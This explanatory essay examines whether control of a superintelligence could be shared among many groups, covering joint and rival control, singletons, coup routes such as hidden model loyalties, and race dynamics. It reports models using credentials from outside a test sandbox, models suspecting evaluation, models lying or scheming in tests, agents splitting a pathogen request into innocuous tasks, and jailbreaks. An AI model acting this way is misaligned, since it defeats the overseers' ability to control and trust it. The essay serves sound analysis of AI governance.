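# Could many groups share control of a superintelligence without anarchy or misuse?

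## What would it mean for many groups to control a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

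Whoever decides what a superintelligence does would have a great deal of power. Some people want that decision spread over many companies, states, communities or individuals because they fear what a single controller could do. Others want very few controllers because they expect many to fight one another or let the means of mass harm spread. Still others would rather nobody built a superintelligence at all. People on all sides often mean different things by "control".

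### Owning, using and steering

An episode from June 2026 shows how these meanings of control differ. Anthropic, an American AI company, owned a model called Fable 5 and sold access to the public. On 12 June it received a US government directive under export-control rules, which normally limit what technology may reach foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic cut off all its customers. The company said the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Bove (2026) reported that the government then spent two weeks working with the company to ensure what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Access was restored at the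 end of the month.

Anthropic owned the model throughout. The customers had access, but lost it in an evening and had no say. The government could stop the model without owning or running it. Control includes both stopping a system and directing it. Directing it means choosing what it works on, what it refuses and how its developers train its successor. Anthropic kept most of the power to direct the model, though the two weeks of talks suggest that the power to stop a model can also give some influence over its direction.

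Fable 5 is not a superintelligence, but the same distinctions would apply to one. A *holder* is a group that can direct a superintelligent system and decide which uses of it to allow. A subscriber who uses the system within limits set by a company is not a holder, and neither is a shareholder who cannot change those limits. If a billion people subscribed to one company's superintelligence, they would all have access to it, but the company would be the only holder.

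### Four arrangements

Under **joint control** there is one system, and it acts on high-stakes matters only when several holders agree. The 2023 OpenAI statement gives an early example, in which major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. It does not specify how those governments would make decisions within the project. One obvious rule is threshold control, under which at least k of n holders must approve an action, and law or cryptography enforces the count. An action fails as soon as n − k + 1 holders refuse. With seven holders and a threshold of five, any three can block an action, and any five can proceed over the objections of the other two. A threshold of seven gives every holder a veto, while a threshold of one lets any holder use the system alone, so control is no longer joint in practice.

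**Rival control** means several comparable systems, each with a different holder. Today's AI market already works this way at a lower level of capability. The technical blog TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of that month. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also allowed for this pattern, suggesting that separate leading efforts could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of capability at the frontier. Any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power would also answer to an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites. The inspectorate could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would carry on without licences.

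**Wide access** comes in two forms. In the first, a company keeps the model and sells the use of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered on two sets of terms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The second form is open weights, where a developer publishes a model's trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, noted one such release on 20 November, a small model called Inkling 2 Mini from the company Thinking Machines. Much stronger open-weight models exist, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the field when Artificial Analysis revised its index in September. A company that sold a superintelligence as a service would remain its only holder, whereas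 publishing the weights would let everyone with enough hardware hold a copy.

Some proposals mix these. OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, and for individual users to be free to steer the systems within those bounds. The public would then help direct a system that it neither owned nor ran. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for making these decisions.

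The fourth arrangement is **a network of lesser agents**, in which a superintelligence might appear without anyone setting out to build one. An agent is an AI program that can carry out tasks with tools, such as searching the web or running code. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "patchwork AGI" whose general ability comes from many agents with complementary skills. In their small-scale example, one agent takes on a financial report, passes the search for filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third and the trend analysis to a fourth, then assembles the results. No single agent could have written the report. They expect economics to favor such networks, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks and a frontier model costs too much. They trace the idea partly to Eric Drexler, who argued in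 2019 that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from many narrow services working together than from one giant agent.

Such a network could have many owners. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), for instance, studies agents that run on people's own devices and find each other through peer-to-peer protocols, with no central platform. Each owner can switch off one piece, but perhaps nobody can direct the whole. People may never even notice that the whole exists. Tomašev and his co-authors suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems across many fields that no member can solve alone.

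### The singleton

Debates about these arrangements often contrast them with a *singleton*, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

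Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that no rival could threaten. It even includes a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour other followers, provided that the code coordinates behaviour worldwide. A singleton can contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

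"One or many?" combines two questions: how many decision-makers have no one above them, and how many people have a say in what each of them does. Joint control of a sufficiently powerful system would produce a singleton, or single top decision-maker, with many groups in charge of it, whereas rival control by three autocrats would avoid a singleton but give almost nobody a say.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Their great drawback is that a bad one brings down the whole civilisation, whereas a badly run state has neighbours that may overtake it or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have tended to merge into larger units, from bands to nation states and beyond. He also thought a singleton could be permanent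 if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

### Who could refuse a dangerous request?

Suppose that somebody asks for the design of a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. The arrangements differ sharply in who could say no.

Under joint control with a threshold of five out of seven, any three holders could block a request, and there would be no second system to ask instead. Under rival control, each holder can refuse only for its own system, so the person asking needs only one holder to approve. As a toy calculation, suppose each of seven holders has a one-in-twenty chance of approving a request it should refuse, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of seven rivals approves is then 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The chance that five or more members of the joint panel approve is about six in a million.

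The real gap would be smaller, because holders who rely on the same screening tools or hear the same cover story will make the same mistakes. The panel would also reject some good requests, since a vaccine project that each member would approve four times in five would get through only about 85% of the time. The calculation also leaves out requests from the holders themselves. A government that wants a biological weapon needs nobody's permission if it controls its own system, but under joint control it would have to persuade four other holders.

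When people use a model through a company's service, the company decides which requests to refuse, and it can change those rules. Anthropic runs Fable 5.2 behind classifiers, programs that screen requests, and these block most biology research tasks. A different model, Opus 5, then answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce refusals of legitimate work, while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Blocks fell by roughly another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, though the company says the protection is as robust as before.

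A company's refusal can also fail. In its June statement, Anthropic said it doubted any provider could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to use monitoring to catch the ones that worked.

A developer can train an open-weights model to refuse certain requests before publishing it. Once the weights are public, anyone able to alter them can try to remove that training on a private machine that no company monitors, which leaves the user as the last person able to refuse a request. A government order like the one of June 2026 would achieve little here, because it worked by making a company shut off a service, and copies on other people's computers do not depend on that service.

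A network of agents might fulfill a harmful request even if owners program their agents to refuse it. For example, an orchestrating agent might divide a request for a pathogen into tasks that look like ordinary laboratory work, and send each task to whichever agent accepts it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a general "problem of many hands", in which it becomes hard to trace who is accountable for an outcome when very many agents contribute to it.

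### Anarchy and misuse

Critics of shared control have two dangers in mind. The first is *anarchy*, which political theorists define as the absence of an authority able to enforce rules on all parties. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a common power over them are in a state of war, by which he meant that they are always ready to fight, even when they aren't fighting. Scholars of international relations apply the idea to states, which have no world government above them. They call the international system anarchic even in a quiet year, when most governments keep most of their treaties because they expect to need each other again. Anarchy in this sense may or may not lead to disorder, but it means that nobody is guaranteed to enforce a bargain.

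Whether rival holders of superintelligence would live in anarchy depends on whether they share an enforcer. Three companies in one country do, as Anthropic's experience in June showed, but three states don't. A harder case is a company whose superintelligence has made it stronger than the government that is supposed to regulate it, because that government may no longer be able to enforce its rules.

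*Misuse*, the other danger, is serious harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system that does what they ask. It differs from an accident and from *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of every group meant to direct them. It is misuse if a terrorist asks an AI system for the design of a pathogen and receives it. It is an accident if a vaccine laboratory works on a strain with a system's help and the strain escapes through a faulty seal. It is loss of control if a system arranges the making of a pathogen although all its holders have forbidden it. Both holders and their customers can commit misuse.

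Anarchy and misuse do not always occur together. Rival governments that let no outsider use their systems would still be in anarchy, with no enforcer above them, but a lone terrorist would have little to misuse. If a world state gave every citizen a powerful model, there would be an enforcer but very possibly also a serious misuse problem.

"Controlled by many groups" also assumes that the systems obey somebody. If they do not, a vote among the holders cannot determine what the machine does. In 2023, OpenAI called making a superintelligence safe an open research question. Evidence from current models is mixed. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39%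 of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Because Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the test, its low rate is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

### Who holds the strongest systems in late 2026

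At the end of 2026 a handful of companies hold the strongest systems. The flagships that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November are all closed, as is Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers use them through a service and, as TecAdmin notes, cannot download them. The three American companies are close together. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, took second place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic's own figures put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on one test of office automation, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Open-weight models are some months behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts their lag on cyber skills at six to seven months and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among them. Altman, whose company sells these models, forecast at a conference in Las Vegas on 1 December that OpenAI's next class of models would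 be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported. If systems like these grew into superintelligences and nothing else changed, a few rival firms would each control their own, and the three leading firms would all be subject to the same government.

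## Why spread control instead of concentrating it?

Three or four rival firms, each with its own superintelligence, would already distribute control, though only weakly. In *Plural AI*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) uses the title phrase to mean broad access to many different models. He thinks several competing companies with closed models carry far less risk than a single laboratory, and that open weights reduce the risk further. Others who favour distribution would not go as far, but they share an argument that no one should control a superintelligence alone. People with unchecked power usually abuse it, and nobody can tell in advance who would be trustworthy. In the past even tyrants needed others to work and fight for them, but superintelligence would remove that need.

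That conclusion is weaker than what many advocates want. It rules out control by a single party, but a council of seven governments jointly controlling one system would satisfy it, as would a world in which nobody built a superintelligence.

### The record of unchecked power

In a July 2026 essay, Naam blames some of the last century's greatest catastrophes on too much power in the hands of one person, government or group. He says the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. Naam himself was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved to the United States at three. His father didn't learn how much the Egyptian government had lied until he could read uncensored books in America.

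The rule of Leopold II of Belgium comes close to a controlled experiment on unchecked power. In Belgium, he reigned under a constitution and a parliament, and people did tolerably well. In the Congo Free State, he ruled from 1885 to 1908 as a private owner, with neither. His agents there enforced rubber quotas by taking hostages and cutting off hands, and by most estimates millions died. The comparison isn't clean, because Leopold also profited from the rubber and shared the racism of his day. Still, a parliament answerable to the Congolese would have had every reason to stop him, whatever his motives.

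The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Bengal starved in 1943 under British rule. China starved under Mao from 1959 to 1961, while officials hid the scale of the disaster from their superiors. Sen argued that rulers who face elections and a free press have a strong reason to prevent famine, while other rulers can ignore it because they never go hungry themselves.

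Some people who favour concentration accept this history but blame it on the rulers' insecurity. Past rulers had to fight for power and were always in danger of losing it, so they had reasons to purge, spy and hoard. A person with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have none of those reasons. Feeding and housing everyone might take only a tiny fraction of what the machines produced, so even a slight preference for other people being happy rather than miserable would be enough to give them good lives. On this view, really secure power might even improve people over time.

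This reply is interesting because it explains the old cases but predicts a different outcome for the new one. However, it must rely on psychology, since nobody has ever held power of that kind. Some of the history also fits it poorly. Leopold had little to fear from the Congolese. Governments in the early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour, yet instead of being generous they drove Native Americans off their land. A secure ruler would also lose ordinary sources of correction, such as friends who object, rivals who publicise mistakes and allies who can leave, and an AI system trained to please its owner would not replace them.

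Another objection to a sole holder applies even if the holder behaves well. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master is unfree on this definition, because nobody could stop the master from becoming cruel. Everyone outside a singleton's ruling group would be in the same position.

The ruler could be the AI itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once suggested, very tentatively, that AI systems might give humans resources according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. In *All Watched Over*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) compares this arrangement to a parent with human children and considers it rather close to a benevolent dictatorship. He wants no single party, including the AI, to have a monopoly on intelligence. He says developers should train models to behave well, but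 a model's personality can't substitute for a democratic process.

### Seizing a state without needing people

The plotters of two failed coups depended on people who could refuse their orders. In April 1961, four French generals took over Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President de Gaulle broadcast an order to disobey them, conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

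In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could remove this dependence. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants can leak a plan, stall or desert. One way to prevent this is to replace them with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. If he replaced enough of them, he could give an illegal order without having to persuade anyone. No single replacement would have to look like part of a coup, since the AI systems might well be cheaper and better at the job.

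Another route is hidden loyalty, in which an insider at an AI company trains a model to serve its customers normally but to favour the insider when an opportunity comes. The company might then sell the model to ministries and armed forces that would never knowingly have accepted it. If the model also helped to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Testers would struggle to detect the loyalty, because the model would behave well in nearly every situation they tried.

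The remaining route is exclusive access, where only a few executives or officials can use a system far ahead of everyone else's. They could run many copies of it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons, while courts, journalists and the rest of the government had only older tools.

Nobody has carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the argument is a forecast. It also assumes that machines can do physical work, because as long as people run the power stations and repair the data centres, they could still hurt a usurper by going on strike. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. If it could take over a country for them, it could perhaps do so for itself, and once they had removed the human staff, few people would be left to help stop it.

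Distribution helps much more with some of these dangers than with others. It directly counters exclusive access, because rivals with comparable systems can detect a plan and resist it. It also helps against hidden loyalties if independent companies build the systems. Naam would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's, and a model from one company is unlikely to share a secret loyalty planted at another. But giving a billion people access to a single company's model would make a hidden loyalty worse, because they would all be taking advice from the same compromised source.

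If a president's army consisted of obedient machines, citizens with excellent AI assistants could organise and publicise what was happening, but they might not be able to stop the president. The protection would have to be inside the army, for instance in systems that refuse unlawful orders and keep records that a court or legislature can read.

### Choosing a holder

According to Naam, supporters of a singleton hope that the most trustworthy people will build it and also get there first. But a race favors speed, and people who stop to check their work may lose. Even a trustworthy winner could lose control, since boards dismiss executives, voters replace governments, and thieves could steal the weights. Barak similarly credits checks and balances for the United States lasting 250 years, rather than presidents who were saints or geniuses.

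Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is therefore giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. A board has limited power to resist a founder who controls the votes that elect it, so this is a weaker check than it first appears.

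However, doubt about people's trustworthiness doesn't by itself favour spreading control, since more holders mean more chances of a bad one. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten rival holders is dangerous.

Spreading control among ten holders is still safer if the other nine can sufficiently limit the damage a dangerous holder does. Let *D* be the harm a dangerous monopolist would do, and *d* the harm a dangerous holder would do with rivals around. If *p* is the chance that a holder is dangerous and *n* is the number of holders, the expected harm is *pD* with a monopoly and *npd* with rivals, assuming harms add up. Spreading control is then safer when *d* is less than *D*/*n*. With ten holders, rivals have to cut the harm from each dangerous holder by more than nine-tenths.

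This seems plausible for tyranny, since one dictator among ten powers has neighbours who can arm themselves, publish the truth and take in refugees. It fails for a weapon that could kill everyone, because *d* and *D* are the same, so one holder is safer than ten. Advocates of distribution tend to have tyranny in mind and advocates of concentration the weapon, and much of their disagreement is about which case superintelligence resembles.

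### What Zuckerberg would distribute

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence should empower individuals. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’* quotes him as saying it "seems dangerous" to treat extreme concentration as the only safe way to handle AI. The magazine contrasts him with Amodei, who has warned that open models are harder to control after release.

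In the August essay, Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and so wins cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, because today one side often has more skill and money. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where everyone's systems could find and repair the weaknesses that a single attacker would otherwise exploit.

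The courtroom is a favourable example. Each lawyer can answer the other's arguments before a judge whom neither controls, and police can enforce the verdict. Rival states with superintelligences would have no such judge. Some harmful uses are also harder to counter than an argument. Giving a second person the ability to design a pathogen, for example, doesn't stop the first from using one.

It's also unclear how much control Zuckerberg would give away. He promises every person an agent that follows that person's goals instead of Meta's, within legal and safety boundaries, and a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. Users would have more say over their agents than most do now. But Meta would still train the models, supply most of the computing power and set the boundaries, so it would remain in control. The private mode would also keep Meta from noticing misuse as it happened.

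Publishing weights would give away more. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, reported that Zuckerberg had become more cautious about doing so, citing the risks of superintelligence. A year later he said that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Under his plan, laboratories would also give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the public release. This is a sensible defence against hackers, but it also gives officials a period of exclusive access, one of the conditions that worry Davidson and his co-authors.

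Meta has an obvious commercial interest in the case for spreading control. Zuckerberg says that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, and that individuals will gain more power if Meta leads. His essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin defends a world with many centres of power and backs defensive technology to make it safe. He has a different kind of interest, because he co-founded Ethereum, the second-biggest blockchain (Roberts, 2026, *Ethereum has long talked a big game*), and a blockchain's appeal depends on people wanting systems without a central operator.

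Barak has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, and he wrote his essay after a discussion with Altman, though he says the views are his own. His criticism of restricted access doesn't obviously serve a company that sells closed models. Naam spent thirteen years at Microsoft and now invests in clean technology, so his stake looks less direct. The other side has interests too, since a company that sells access to a closed model would gain from rules against open ones. None of this shows that anyone's argument is wrong, but it is a reason to look closely when the safe policy is also the profitable one.

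### One controller and the end of the race

The case for concentration starts from the possibility that a superintelligence could design a cheap weapon that could kill millions of people. Every additional group that controlled a superintelligence would then be another group that might use such a weapon. Defenders could try to prepare for particular weapons, but they would need defenses against every weapon a superintelligence could invent, and they would need them in place before the first attack. Deterrence works best among a few governments that can identify one another and have a lot to lose, and it works badly against a small sect that wants to die. Controls on materials, like those on enriched uranium, are less useful when weapons can be made from ordinary materials.

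A sole controller could prevent this by stopping anyone else from building or copying a comparable system, and could do so early, while training one still required a large, conspicuous data centre. It could also end the race between developers, which is the kind of coordination problem that Bostrom said any singleton could solve. A company that fears falling a month behind a rival has a reason to cut a safety test short, but with no rivals it could spend a year on the test.

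A monopoly could achieve these things where voluntary restraint might fail, but its holder would have to work to keep it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the American government was unwilling to fight a war to stop others from trying to build one. A sole holder of superintelligence would have to find every secret project and shut it down, by force if necessary. As training became cheaper, it would have to search smaller buildings and eventually perhaps private homes.

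Advocates of distribution fear an authority with those powers. Naam calls the proposed solutions themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism. Barak accepts that the dangers of AI are real but points out that governments have used real threats to take away freedoms before. There were Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was dealing with terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks, in hindsight, that the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. But that judgement depends on how bad the threat was, and neither Soviet spies nor terrorists had a weapon that could end civilisation.

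The promise to end the race also has a timing problem, because the race ends only after someone has won it. Until then, the prospect of permanent supremacy gives every competitor more reason to hurry and gives those who expect to lose a reason to sabotage the leader.

Many people who want few superintelligences still want many people to have a say in them. They would let a legislature or an alliance set the systems' goals. This partly addresses the fear of tyranny without publishing anything dangerous. But the legislature has to gain the power to make the systems' operators obey before the operators become too powerful to overrule. Barak doubts that people can reach a decentralised future by centralised means. He compares the attempt to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

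### Chaos, dystopia and other possibilities

Tristan Harris, a former technology designer known for his criticism of social media, thinks supporters of centralised and decentralised AI are each right about the dangers of the other option. In *The Narrow Path*, a Vancouver talk, Harris (2025) calls the decentralised option "Let It Rip". Everyone gets the latest models, including scientists, small businesses and developing countries, but also fraudsters, hackers and people who want to do dangerous things with biology. He expects the result to be chaos. Under the centralised option, which he calls "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or states control AI. He expects this to lead to dystopia, with enormous concentrations of wealth and governments that can watch everybody. He complains that people who like the benefits of one option avoid talking about its probable result.

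Harris doesn't put a number on "probable", and experience so far supports him only in part. Since he spoke, developers have published open models much stronger than those of April 2025. Fraud and hacking are real problems, but these models have not caused general chaos. That should reassure us only a little about superintelligence, because today's open models can't do what he fears most from later ones.

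Chaos could also lead to lockdown, which Harris presents as society's response to it. After a large attack, a frightened public might well accept surveillance that it would have rejected before. A reckless policy of distribution could then end in the concentration that its supporters wanted to prevent.

There are other possibilities, though. Harris draws decentralisation and centralisation as separate axes on a chart, and proposes a "narrow path" that matches power with responsibility at every level. He points to cases in which governments accepted limits, such as the treaty against nuclear testing and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. His first steps for AI include product liability and better protection for whistleblowers. These would improve the behaviour of companies in a country with working courts, but would do much less to restrain a company or state with a decisive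 lead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts about AI, has described a more ambitious alternative. In a conversation with Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he imagined governments agreeing to limit AI development and using devices in the hardware to verify compliance. There would be only a handful of superintelligent systems, but citizens would decide democratically what values these should have. He put the odds of this future at roughly 25–30%.

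Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the choice between spreading control and concentrating it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, so it hardly matters who has it first. They want an international ban. Harris's talk partly supports this view, since he says that nobody can reliably control AI and cites models that lied or schemed in tests. If he is right, matching power with responsibility won't be enough, because the responsible people won't be able to reliably control the AI either. Like a monopoly, a ban would need inspectors and some way to punish cheats, but the inspectors wouldn't need their own superintelligence unless somebody had already cheated.

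### What would change Naam's mind

Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. He expects AI, like the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, to bring accidents, malicious use and side effects, but large benefits overall. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks Alexander was right to fear for the Church, as Luther's followers would soon show, but wrong to think printing would leave the world worse off.

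The comparison explains why he distrusts rulers who call a technology too dangerous for ordinary people, but it doesn't rule out that some technologies are. A reader of Naam's July essay replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Naam said he would reconsider his preference for spreading control if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". In that case, one dangerous holder among ten could do as much harm as a dangerous monopolist. Naam and his opponents therefore roughly agree on what would make distribution a mistake, but they disagree about whether that risk is real and who should have to prove it.

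Concentrating control and publishing a model's weights might both be permanent mistakes, so it is hard to justify placing the whole burden of proof on one side. A tyrannical singleton could suppress everyone who wanted to undo it. If published weights proved lethal, copies would already be on thousands of private machines. Zuckerberg says of biological and chemical risks that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That could work for a model run as a service, provided the first example is small enough to survive, but not for published weights.

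## Would control stay spread, or would one group pull ahead?

People who argue over how many holders there should be assume that the number can be chosen. If one company pulled far enough ahead, it could end its rivals' control whatever anyone else preferred. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. Its owner could use it to establish a singleton but might choose not to, much as the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse in 1949.

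### What a four-month lead is worth

If a leader and a follower both double their capability every *T* months, and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is *L*/*T* doublings ahead. It is therefore 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable.

| Doubling time | Follower 1 month behind | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 128 |
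| Half a month | 4 | 256 | 16,384 |

A four-month lead makes a group twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, but 256 times as capable if it doubles every half-month. As long as the doubling time stays fixed, that ratio does too, so the leader doesn't pull further ahead in relative terms.

That changes if growth accelerates. AI systems that help design better AI systems could make each doubling arrive sooner than the last, which is the idea behind recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months, each later one takes half as long, and a follower goes through the same stages four months after the leader. After twelve months, the leader has reached four times its starting capability and the follower twice, a ratio of 2. Three and a half months later, the follower is still four months behind, but the leader is at 32 times and the follower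 at about 3.6, a ratio of 9.

In a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote a similar example from Bostrom. One project is six months ahead of another. Each needs nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover point.

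Diminishing returns would instead shrink the leader's relative advantage. If capability grew with the square of time, a leader one year in would be 2.25 times as capable as a follower four months behind. After four years, the ratio would fall to 1.2. One equation covers all these cases: d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^*p*, where *C* is capability, *k* sets the speed and *p* describes how strongly current capability feeds further progress. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. If *p* is above 1, the ratio grows (the halving example has *p* = 2), and if it is below 1, the ratio shrinks (the squared example has *p* = ½).

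Nobody knows what *p* would be for a superintelligence. Training results hint that it would be below 1, because each equal reduction in a model's error requires multiplying the data and computing power again. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, however capable the designer. If a new training run takes three months, a leader four months ahead has time for only about one extra generation of models. But a system might improve the software around a model, or learn while it works, without a new training run, and those cycles could be much shorter. The evidence leans only weakly against an explosive takeoff by a single project, because it comes from how people run AI companies today.

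"Capability" in this arithmetic is also a hypothetical quantity. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests, puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5 at 161, but that doesn't make Fable 7% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A doubling could refer to how many copies of a system a company can run, how fast they work or how long a job they can finish, each with its own *T*. A company with 256 times its rival's ability to write software would not have the same advantage in winning elections.

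### The race so far

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none stayed there for 100 days.

The leading company changed less often than the leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts a change of leader whenever a new model's estimated score is higher, even if the difference is within the margin of error. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie.

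Close results like these are hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever gets ahead stays ahead. But they cover only models that companies have made available for testing. A company could be further ahead with a system it uses internally, and a runaway lead would probably begin with such a system.

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close too. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the software engineer yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in June and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer general estimate as of late November, though a September test of reasoning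 about furniture assembly found a lag of about seven months, similar to the lag in cyber skills.

The gap between the leading company and its followers widens and narrows in cycles, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length before answering, and then others work out how it did so and catch up. Some followers get very close. The newsletter Interconnects reported that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third on the Artificial Analysis index despite Moonshot's far smaller resources.

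National leads have lasted longer than company leads. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Frequent changes in which American company leads are therefore weak evidence about whether control would stay spread among countries.

These backward-looking lags all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts them with a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower progresses at the leader's former pace. If a follower is four months behind and progresses at half that pace, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the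 leader will have advanced further.

### Can followers keep copying?

Computing power is the main obstacle to keeping control spread among many groups. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with a tenth of the hardware can try to keep up by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods or training on the output of their models.

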